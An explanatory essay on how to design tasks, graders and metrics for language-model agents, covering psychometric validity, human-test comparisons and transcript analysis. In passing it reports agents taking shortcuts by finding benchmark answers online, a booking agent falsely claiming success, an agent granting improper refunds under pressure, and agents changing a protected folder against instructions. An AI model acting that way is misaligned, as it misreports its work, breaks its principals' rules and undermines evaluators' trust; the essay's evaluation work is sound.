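# Designing evaluation tasks and metrics for language-model agents

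## What an evaluation of a language-model agent consists of

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system an input, applies a rule to the output, and draws a conclusion about what the system can do or tends to do. For years, evaluators of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, asked a single question and took a single answer, and many of the questions came from exams and psychological tests for people. Developers now also deploy LLMs as agents, which carry out a job over many steps, opening files, running programs, searching the web and changing things as they go. A test of an agent has more parts than a question and an answer key, and each part can go wrong separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices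 for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

An LLM by itself takes in text (often images too) and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software, called the *harness*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the history of the job and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. If the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, say to read a file, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. The model keeps no memory of the job between calls, so all its information about the job comes from the prompt.

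### How developers train the model

An LLM produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In words, the formula that Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, use is:

P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The software then either draws a token at random from this distribution or takes the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how varied the random draws are. Because of these draws, the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next.

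Language models are trained in stages, though recipes differ and, as van Duijn and colleagues note, companies seldom publish theirs in full. In *pretraining*, developers collect trillions of tokens of text and adjust θ so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They do this by maximizing the sum of the logarithm of that probability over all positions in the text. The text needs no human labels because the correct answer at each position is the next token. The result is a *base model*, which has learned a lot about language and many facts but only continues documents. Given a question, it may write three more, as if continuing a worksheet.

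*Fine-tuning* makes the model usable. Developers first train it further on a much smaller set of demonstrations, such as prompts with good replies, step-by-step solutions and examples of tool use. People then compare alternative replies, and developers train a separate *reward model* to predict which ones people prefer. Developers then adjust the LLM so that it writes replies that the reward model scores highly. Training the LLM on this feedback is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

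A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the program gives each attempt a reward, for instance +1 if the number is right or the code compiles and −1 if not. Training then updates the parameters θ to make attempts like the higher-reward ones more probable. Mathematics and programming problems suit this method and also make up many of the tests developers use to compare models, so this training can affect what a score on those tests means.

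### The parts of an evaluation

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a small evaluation whose parts are easy to identify. A researcher wants to know whether a model can do mathematics. She writes 1,000 strings of the form "Calculate X * Y =", where X and Y are three-digit integers, gives each one to the model, and counts how often the model answers correctly.

The *construct* is what she wants to measure, the ability to do mathematics, which nobody can observe directly. Each string, together with its criterion of success, is a *task*. Multiplication is only one of many kinds of task she could have chosen to represent mathematics. The *conditions* are everything about how the model attempts the task, including whether it may write out its working, whether it has a calculator, how many attempts it gets, and what temperature the software uses. The *grader* is the program that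 compares the reply with the right answer. A grader that accepts only "56088" will wrongly reject "56,088".

The *metric* turns a thousand verdicts into one number. The encyclopedia's example uses two metrics, accuracy and mean error, which can give very different results. A model that gets only the last digit wrong, every time, has an accuracy of zero but a very small mean error. The final component is the *claim*. "This model multiplies three-digit integers correctly 90% of the time without a calculator" stays close to the data, while "This model can do mathematics" goes far beyond it.

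Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, used much the same chain to review 445 LLM benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a metric for comparing models. They call the construct a "phenomenon". For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are word problems with short answers, and the metric is exact match with the correct answer.

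Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, defines a *trial* as one attempt at a task and the *transcript* as the full record of the trial's messages, tool calls and results. It distinguishes the transcript from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. A booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, so a grader has to check the database to tell whether the booking succeeded. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together, which readers of published scores often miss.

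In an invented example, a company asks an agent to replace an outdated library throughout a large software project and says in its first message never to edit one particular folder. The job runs to hundreds of messages, and at some point the harness replaces the older ones with a summary to save space. The construct is whether the agent still obeys an opening instruction late in a long job. The grader is a program that compares the folder before and after the job, and the metric is the share of trials in which the folder is unchanged.

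Suppose the folder has changed. If the summary left out the rule against editing it, the rule wasn't in the model's prompt when it made the edit, so the edit is poor evidence that the model disregards instructions. If the summary kept the rule, the edit is much stronger evidence. The grader can also miss a violation. If an agent edits the folder and later restores it, the agent has broken the rule, but the folder ends up unchanged and only the transcript shows the edit.

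### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have studied when to trust a test score for about a century, and they divide the question into two parts. One is *reliability*, or consistency, and Ye and colleagues describe reliable results as stable across time, contexts and raters. In the folder example, reliability is high if another fifty trials give about the same share of intact folders, and if two people who read the same transcript agree on whether the agent broke the rule. Benchmark authors have often neglected reliability. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, dating from 2018 to 2024, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

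The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations issue jointly, define *validity* as how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. Shepard (2016) calls this the consensus definition and stresses that it joins interpretation and use, so a test is never valid in general. For example, the same score on the same thousand strings in the multiplication test may be good evidence about multiplication but poor evidence about mathematics.

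A score can be reliable without being valid. If the task gives the agent no reason to touch the protected folder, the agent will leave it intact in every trial. It will score 100% whenever the evaluation is repeated, but the score will carry almost no information about obedience. It is harder for a score to be valid without being reliable, because a score that varies widely between runs cannot be good evidence for much.

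*Construct validity* is the narrower question of whether a test measures the construct in its name. Bean and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for it. Content validity is the extent to which the tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct. The multiplication test has little of it, because it includes no geometry or proofs. Predictive validity is the extent to which the score predicts later performance. Scores should also correlate strongly with scores on tests of similar things (convergent evidence) and weakly with scores on tests of different things (discriminant evidence). Of the reviewed articles, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity for their benchmark.

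*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for validating AI evaluations, recommends first writing down the claim and deciding whether it concerns a construct, such as obedience, or a criterion, which can be checked directly. This saves work because a company that only wants to know whether its agent edits a particular folder in a particular harness can count the edits and doesn't need a theory of obedience.

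### How tests for people came into use

Researchers were giving machines human tests before LLMs existed. Ye and colleagues trace the practice to 1964, when Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved parts of intelligence tests. By 2003, other researchers were proposing "psychometric AI", systems that would excel at every established test of mental ability. Human tests are attractive because they already exist, specialists have often spent years checking them, and they come with human scores for comparison.

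*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) argues for borrowing experiments from psychology to evaluate agents. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, worked with agents that contained no language model and learned by trial and reward to act in a 3D game world. Some played well, but it was hard to tell what they had learned, because success in a rich game depends on several abilities at once and allows more than one strategy. Psychologists had long dealt with that problem by designing experiments that isolate one faculty at a time, so the researchers built a virtual laboratory inside the game. The agent stands in front of a simulated monitor and answers by turning its gaze to a target, in classic experiments such as finding an odd item in a display or tracking several moving objects.

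In these experiments, UNREAL, a leading agent of the time, had worse visual acuity than people even at the same image resolution, and it learned faster about large targets than about small ones. Leibo and colleagues then added a simple model of the fovea, the sharp centre of the human retina, and the agent improved both in the laboratory and in a game of laser tag that they had not designed for the purpose. They acknowledged that people and agents did the experiments under different conditions. A human participant hears the instructions and finishes in about an hour, whereas the agents could not understand language and had to learn each experiment through long training, much as laboratory monkeys do.

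Five years later the borrowed tests were exams, and the purpose had shifted from diagnosis to display. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contained a long table of professional and academic exams with the score of the new model, that of its predecessor GPT-3.5, and an estimate of the percentile among human test takers. A few rows give the flavour:

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for US lawyers) | 298 of 400 (~90th percentile) | 213 of 400 (~10th) |
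| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (~88th) | 149 (~40th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 169 of 170 (~99th) | 154 of 170 (~63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (~54th) | 4 of 6 (~54th) |
| AP English Literature (secondary school) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

OpenAI did no training aimed at these exams. Where some of the questions had appeared in the training data, it also ran the exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. On multiple-choice questions the base model did about as well as the version after RLHF, which suggests that the ability came mostly from pretraining. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, so the table is of historical interest only, but the practice has continued. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 38.2% of the benchmarks drew on human exams or other pre-existing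 sources. Whether such a score means the same for a model as for a person is a question of what psychologists call measurement invariance.

### Three demands on a metric

A useful score must be robust, interpretable and operationally meaningful. A score is *robust* if it stays nearly the same when irrelevant details change, such as the run or the wording of the prompt. It is *interpretable* if a reader can infer from it what the system can or will do. It is *operationally meaningful* if it predicts something that a user, developer or regulator has to make a decision about.

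GPT-4's bar exam result shows how much an easily understood score can depend on the comparison group. Newspapers widely repeated that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10% of test takers", but the body that writes the exam publishes no official percentiles, so any percentile has to be calculated against a chosen group. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* took the reported score of 298 as given and compared it with several groups. The score was near the 90th percentile among people who sat a February exam in Illinois, most of whom had already failed in July. It was at about the 68th percentile among the July candidates, about the 62nd among people taking the exam for the first time, and between the 45th and the 48th among those who passed.

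The same paper also raises doubts about practical use. The exam tests general legal principles and relies heavily on multiple-choice questions, which lawyers don't answer in their work. On the essays, arguably the part of the exam closest to legal work, GPT-4 reached only about the 15th percentile among those who passed. A law firm deciding whether to use the model for drafting would have learned little from the headline figure.

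A score can also be stable but hard to interpret. The usual metric for game-playing agents was mean reward, the average number of points per episode. With enough episodes it can be very stable, but it is nearly meaningless to anyone who does not know the game. Leibo and colleagues preferred thresholds, such as the smallest shape that an agent can identify, because these are "immediately interpretable and actionable, unlike mean reward values". If a job requires an agent to recognize shapes of a certain size, the threshold shows whether the agent is a candidate.

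In the folder example, a judge model might read each transcript and award an "instruction-following score" that averages 7.3 out of 10. That average could be perfectly repeatable and still not help the company decide whether to let the agent run overnight. Knowing that the agent edited the folder in 3 of 100 trials, each time after the summary, would help, provided that the trials resemble the company's own jobs.

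## Why a score on a human test can mean something else for a model

A language model can take almost any written test made for people, because it only has to answer in the right format. The usual scoring rules then give it a bar exam score, an IQ or a personality profile, as they would a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such a score doesn't measure the human trait unless someone has shown that the test also works for models. They compare the usual practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse for it to measure.

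They accept that asking models and people the same questions can reveal something about what models can do, but they object to how the scores are interpreted.

### How psychologists calibrate a test

Sühr and colleagues' main example is a personality inventory based on the Big Five model, which describes how people differ on five traits: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists write statements, called items, that they expect to be related to one of the traits, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each item describes them. One item for open-mindedness is "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things".

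The psychologists then give the items to a sample of the test's intended population, in this case English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They run a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying variables that could explain why the answers to certain items rise and fall together. If an item doesn't correlate with its intended trait, they rewrite it or drop it and collect more answers. They usually check the final selection on respondents whose answers they didn't use to make it. They use the test to score individuals and predict behaviour only after these steps, and only for people from the same population.

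Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist, explains in Communications of the ACM that exam writers try out candidate questions on students, keep those that separate stronger students from weaker ones, and throw out the rest. He points out that this selection guarantees nothing about test takers who aren't human.

Exam designers drop questions that every student answers correctly, because those questions don't distinguish between students. As a result, exams don't test abilities that practically all human candidates share, and a model may lack some of them. For example, exams for law graduates have had little reason to check whether candidates invent court cases, but Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

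A test calibrated on people can fail on a model in two ways. Sühr and colleagues call the first *population mismatch*. Psychologists estimated the link between items and traits using data from people, and the link may be different in models. For a similar reason, nobody would give a university admission test to young children. The second is *construct mismatch*, where the trait itself may not apply to models. The Big Five summarize differences in thought, feeling and behavior among people, who have bodies and social lives. Models may differ from one another in quite different ways, and if so, better-translated items wouldn't help.

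### Averages that look human

Many studies have given a model a personality inventory, averaged its answers for each trait, found no significant difference from the human averages, and concluded that the model has a human-like personality. Sühr and colleagues object that such studies were almost bound to get this result. In one reference sample, the human averages for the five traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66, close to the middle of the scale, and a model can score in that range without responding to the content of the items.

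The reason is that inventories contain *reverse-keyed* items. An extraversion scale might include both "is talkative" and "is quiet", and since agreeing with the second indicates low extraversion, the scorer subtracts that answer from 6. Take a scale of ten items, five of them reverse-keyed, and a model that answers 4 ("agree a little") every time. It gets 4 points on each ordinary item and 6 − 4 = 2 on each reversed one:

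(5 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 10 = 3

The result is inside the human range. Any constant answer *a* gives the same average, because (*a* + (6 − *a*)) / 2 is always 3. A model that answered at random would also average about 3 in the long run. Sühr and colleagues had observed constant answering in an earlier study of chat models.

A model's average scores are also weak evidence against a claim about its personality. If they are far from the human mean, a defender of the claim can say that the model simply has an unusual personality. Sühr and colleagues recall a similar problem in image recognition, where researchers mapped the parts of a picture that a neural network supposedly relied on. The maps looked convincing until others got similar ones from networks with random weights. A claim about a model's personality likewise needs a test that it could fail, and the pattern of answers across items provides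 one. People who agree that they are talkative usually disagree that they are quiet, but a model that answers 4 to every item agrees with both statements.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists describe the relation between a trait and the answer to item *i* with an equation:

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

X_i is the score on the item, and ξ is the respondent's true level of the trait. The intercept α_i is the expected score when ξ is zero. The *factor loading* λ_i is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit, and it equals Cov(X_i, ξ) / Var(ξ). The noise term ε_i contains everything else that affects the score.

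*Measurement invariance* means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In the notation that Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician William Meredith, it requires

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every score, every trait level y and every group g, where F is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a score at or below a given value.

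Suppose, as an invented example, that an item has a loading of 0.5 for both people and models, but training has made models more inclined to agree with whatever they read, so the intercept is 2 for people and 3 for models. A person with a trait level of 3 has an expected score of 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. A model with a trait level of 1 has the same expected score, 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. Comparing only their scores would wrongly suggest that their trait levels are equal. Equal loadings, a property called *metric invariance*, are therefore not enough for comparing group averages, because the intercepts must also be equal.

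Researchers check for invariance by estimating the intercepts and loadings separately in each group and testing whether they differ between groups. If they do, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups, assuming both have it.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the comparison with an early version of GPT-4. They gave it the 60-item inventory 100 times at a temperature of 1.0, with its previous answers left in the prompt, and set the loadings beside published ones from 470 people. For the item about being inventive, the loadings on the five traits were:

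| Trait | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A loading of at least 0.3 in either direction counts as high. In people, the item has a high loading only on open-mindedness, as its writers intended. In GPT-4, it has no high loading, and it loads about as much on neuroticism as on open-mindedness. Because the scores are standardized, squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

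One problem with this comparison is that GPT-4 gave the same answer in all 100 runs to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to leave those items out. A harder problem is that 100 runs of one model are not obviously comparable to 470 different people. If GPT-4 has a single level of open-mindedness, then ξ doesn't vary between runs, so Var(ξ) is zero and the loading is undefined. The runs would then differ only because tokens are drawn at random.

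Sühr and colleagues concede that treating one model as a population is disputable. The alternative is to treat each model as an individual, but that requires defining a representative sample of models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500, many of them variants of a few pretrained models. They also report that invariance failed in their earlier experiments, where they created variation by giving the model different personas or a random first answer. Their comparison is a good example of how to check for invariance, and one old model failed it, but it can't establish whether models in general would fail.

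Other researchers have found loadings much closer to the human ones. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-item survey about Amazon's product recommendations to 248 people and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3. Each model answered it 500 times. The survey applies the Technology Acceptance Model, the theory that people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. The loadings ran from 0.78 to 0.93 for people and from 0.86 to 0.94 for GPT-4o. Only LLaMA-2 had an item with a loading below the usual threshold of 0.5. Li and colleagues conclude that psychometric methods are largely valid for these models.

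In Li and colleagues' human data, ease of use had a much stronger effect on the intention to buy than usefulness did, with coefficients of 0.65 and 0.22. In GPT-4o's answers the order was reversed, at 0.30 for ease of use and 0.46 for usefulness, and the other three models reversed it too. Li and colleagues count this as agreement because all the coefficients are positive and statistically significant, but a shop that used the models to decide what to improve would have chosen usefulness, even though ease of use mattered more to the people surveyed.

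The procedure may also have raised the loadings. To get varied answers, the researchers assigned a random answer to the first question and had the model answer the rest with all earlier answers in its context. After a 2 for one aspect of usefulness, the model may give the next aspect a 2 as well, only because that is consistent with the earlier answer.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Loadings describe how answers relate to a trait inferred from other answers, but a developer who gives a model a test for sexism presumably wants to know whether it will treat women unfairly at work. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) directly examined the link between test scores and behavior in 17 models, using three established questionnaires, each paired with a realistic task.

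For sexism, they paired the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory with writing reference letters. Each model wrote letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations, and a program counted stereotyped words, such as "warm" for women and "confident" for men. For racism, they paired the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale with housing advice, and measured how much better off the neighbourhoods a model steered white users towards were than those it steered Black users towards. For morality, they paired the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity, with advice on everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld the relevant value.

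The questionnaires did reasonably well on some of the traditional checks. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 144 people who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency more. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism inventory, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86%. As theory predicts, sexism correlated with racism across models (0.47), benevolent sexism with respect for authority (0.43), and hostile sexism negatively with regard for fairness (−0.37).

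The models' questionnaire scores were a poor guide to their behaviour. Jung and colleagues ranked 16 of the models by questionnaire score and again by behaviour in the task. For every construct, the two rankings had a weak positive correlation or a negative one. The correlation was negative for sexism and racism, so models that behaved worse tended to get better scores. Larger models in a family tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more bias in their housing advice. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the bias measure rose from 0.86 for the model with 7 billion parameters to 3.21 for the one with 72 billion.

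Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. That would explain why the questionnaires agree with one another but don't predict how the model behaves in such tasks. A model could have learned from human text which opinions are objectionable and which ones go together, and it could reject them all when asked but still write letters the same way as before.

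The result is stronger for racism than for sexism. On the letter-writing measure of sexism, all 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, with standard deviations between repeated runs of up to 0.14, so their order is partly noise. The housing scores, which measured racism, ranged from 0.01 to 3.21 and varied much less between runs relative to that spread. Each construct also had only one task, and a different task for sexism might have ranked the models differently. Still, anyone who had used these questionnaires to pick the least biased model for housing advice would have made a poor choice.

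### Equal scores from different processes

Ability tests avoid the problem of self-description, because the respondent has to do something and can get it wrong. But psychologists often use these tests to learn how people reach their answers. In a digit-span task, for example, a person repeats a series of numbers from memory. Psychologists look at how long a series the person can repeat and where the errors fall, since people tend to remember the beginning and end better than the middle.

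In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, mostly classics of cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent did the full set 50 times. People and agents used the same web pages. An agent received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as a click at specific coordinates, which the software carried out.

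On 13 of the 30 tasks, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the scores of people and agents. The typical gap on these tasks was only 0.08 standard deviations. They then trained a classifier for each task to tell people from agents, using features of how the respondent did the task. In a gambling game with four decks of cards, the features included how often the player stayed with a deck after winning and switched after losing. In a picture puzzle like those websites use to block bots, they included the order in which the player clicked the tiles.

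Each result is an AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the 13 tasks with equal scores, classifiers that used the process features reached an average of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for those that used only the scores.

Some of that gap may come from the set-up. The agent clicks by naming coordinates in text, not by moving a hand, so differences in where and in what order it clicks may reflect its interface as much as its way of solving the problem. This applies less to the card game, since choosing a deck needs little motor skill. The human sample was also small and came from one recruitment platform, and each task had at most ten trials. Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, which presumably has an interest in telling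 people from machines.

A model's score can be correct even if the model uses a different process from a person, just as a pocket calculator gives correct answers though it multiplies differently from a schoolchild. The difference in process matters when someone generalizes from the score. If a person can repeat eight digits, psychologists can infer something about that person's working memory, and so about their ability to do mental arithmetic or follow a complicated sentence, because the same limited capacity affects all of these. An agent may have repeated the digits by reading them back from its prompt, so its score may not support the same inferences. Rmus and colleagues didn't test whether equal scores on their tasks go with equal performance elsewhere, so their study gives a reason for caution about such inferences but doesn't show how often they fail.

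### The case for people as the reference

The strongest defence of human comparisons comes from researchers who want to know how far AI systems are from *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system with the full breadth of human cognitive abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this question, developed at Google DeepMind. In this framework, a system must be both highly capable and highly general to count as AGI, and people are a key reference point for both. A system with all the cognitive capabilities of people would be a historic milestone and have many applications. Researchers need to measure people to determine whether a system has reached human level.

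Burnell and colleagues see no better place to start than psychology and neuroscience, which have spent decades working out which abilities let people cope with a complicated and changing world. They draw ten faculties from this research. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Burnell and colleagues think that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably turn out to have abilities that people lack.

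The evaluation has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want the tasks to isolate particular abilities, to vary in format and difficulty for people, and to stay private so that the answers can't get into training data. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

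Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each and will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further checks before concluding much, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

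Much of this approach answers the objections to reusing old exams. The tasks are new, the human scores come from the same conditions, and the comparison group is stated in advance, so a percentile can't shift with the choice of group, as GPT-4's did on the bar exam. Rmus and colleagues' evidence about models and people using different processes doesn't undermine the approach either, as long as the claim is only about what the system accomplishes on the tasks.

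If a system beats 70% of adults on six attention tasks, placing it at the 70th percentile in attention assumes that the tasks measure a single faculty in machines, as they do in people, and that a seventh task would give a similar result. In people, researchers can check this by looking at whether those who do well on one attention task also do well on the others. Researchers would have to repeat the check for models, and a model that excelled on five tasks and failed the sixth completely could still get a respectable average. Burnell and colleagues list poor isolation of a faculty among the sources of uncertainty in their profiles.

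Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they require that the human participants get the same tools.

Many of the tasks also didn't exist when the framework came out. Burnell and Kelly (2026) saw the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and their accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these abilities. The link between a system's profile and its performance in practical work is still mostly a hypothesis. It is reasonable to expect a system that can't plan to do badly on long jobs, but Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to demonstrate such relationships.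 They consider it essential to test a system on the actual workflow before deploying it, whatever its profile.

### Benchmarks as rankings

One could also use benchmarks only to rank models, without trying to measure traits. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends this use, and Sühr and colleagues present his view as the main alternative to their own. Machine-learning researchers can try any method they like, provided it improves the result on a shared test, and Hardt credits this rule with much of the field's progress. A score used this way only has to rank better methods above worse ones, whether or not it measures a trait.

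There is good evidence that a test can rank models consistently even when their scores change with the data. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy changed considerably on the new pictures, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same. Later studies found stable rankings under many other changes to the data.

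Sühr and colleagues accept this use of benchmarks, but within limits. Rankings are stable when the models have learned from the same data, as they had in much of the research on image recognition. People and language models learn from different data, so a model that beats people on one task may lose to them on a closely related one. Commercial language models usually differ in their training data too, because each developer chooses its own. Other researchers have found cases in which performance on the original test and on a changed version had no correlation, or a negative one.

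A ranking also depends on the mix of questions. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all questions, a gain of 10 percentage points in law adds as many correct answers as a gain of 58 points in chemistry. A developer can therefore move a model above a rival that is much better at chemistry by training it on legal texts. The ranking would correctly reflect the number of right answers, but nobody would say that legal training had raised the model's general intelligence.

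The study by Jung and colleagues shows that a ranking can be badly misleading when the test is a proxy for something else. They compared only the order of the models, which is all that Hardt's view requires, and the racism questionnaire tended to rank them in the wrong order for housing advice.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Of the claims based on human tests, a comparison of task performance is the easiest to support. Claiming that "GPT-5 did as well as these 97 people on this card game" requires equal conditions, enough people and runs, and questions that weren't in the model's training data. A claim that the model did worse also needs care. In a study by Rmus and colleagues, agents did worse than people on many tasks with moving images, but the agents saw only still screenshots, so their scores give little evidence of how well they would judge movement if they could see it. Psychologists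 call a requirement separate from the ability being tested, such as being able to see the movement here, an auxiliary demand.

Measurement invariance is necessary but not sufficient for comparing levels of a trait between people and models, and a claim that they share the trait requires far more. Sühr and colleagues adopt a strict definition of validity, under which a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Psychologists needed decades of experiments to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory in people.

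A high correlation between two tests of "machine intelligence" is weak evidence that either one measures intelligence, because both scores might reflect the amount of computation that went into pretraining. Researchers who study models have an advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's training data or prompt, leave everything else alone, and see whether the score moves as the theory predicts. So far the evidence for shared personality traits is thin, although a failed test of invariance doesn't prove that models have no personality.

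A questionnaire might predict what models do for reasons unrelated to why it works in people, so a developer could use it even if models don't have the trait it measures in people. The developer would still need evidence that scores correlate with the behaviour in models. Jung and colleagues looked for such a correlation and didn't find one.

A company that wants its agent to leave a folder alone could give the agent the conscientiousness items from a personality inventory. To trust the score, the company would have to give the same items to several agents, run them all on long jobs with a protected folder, and check whether the high scorers edited the folder less often. The company would already know from those jobs which agents edit the folder, so the items would be useful only if it could then skip such jobs for the next agent.

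## Reading transcripts and rating behaviour before a metric exists

Evaluators choose better metrics after watching the agent work, so they usually begin with subjective measures. They read transcripts, note what strikes them and judge the result. Their judgements differ, but they can notice behaviour that nobody had thought to score.

For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of transcripts from well-known agent benchmarks and compared their findings with reports from AI safety organisations. Some agents had found the answers to hacking challenges on blogs, and others the solution to a programming problem in a later version of the same project. A grader that checks only the final answer counts both as successes. Failures can also give a wrong impression of an agent's ability, for example when the harness lacks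 a tool that the task requires.

Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer requests under an airline's written policy while a second model plays the customer. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two models then read the transcripts and judged whether the result should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected actions that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

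On average, the 13 agents tested succeeded in all five attempts on 20.8% of the tasks. Excluding the faulty tasks raised that average to 40.0%. Dropping tasks that nearly every agent fails will always raise an average, so the faults themselves are better evidence that the benchmark understated the agents' abilities.

The transcripts also showed how agents behaved when the simulated customer pressed them to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

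Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that evaluators should write better tasks, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut an agent will find in a long job.

### From notes to a codebook

Social scientists call this kind of reading *qualitative coding*. Readers attach short labels, or codes, to passages and compare the passages that share a label. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a version for AI transcripts in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They advise choosing some transcripts at random and others deliberately, such as runs that ended suspiciously fast, runs that nearly hit a limit, and tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results. Readers should read some transcripts in full, but for others the start and end may be enough.

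Suppose the company in the folder example samples 50 transcripts, mostly of long jobs in which the harness replaced older messages with a summary. Two readers begin without a list of categories and write down what the agent did and where. They mostly see agents run a formatting program over the whole project, which changes the protected files too, rather than open a protected file and edit it, as the readers had expected. One agent notices the change and restores the files. Another copies the folder elsewhere and edits the copy. The company's before-and-after comparison would miss these last two cases. Since the company picked long jobs on purpose, the share of broken rules in this sample is a poor estimate of the share in all its jobs.

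The readers then label what they saw. If one writes "forgets the rule" and the other writes "ignores the rule", both are guessing at a cause. People are used to explaining behaviour by motives, and it is easy to do the same with an agent that writes fluent English, but motives, like personality traits, may not carry over from people to models. A safer label describes what anyone can check in the transcript, such as "changes a protected file; the summary contains the rule".

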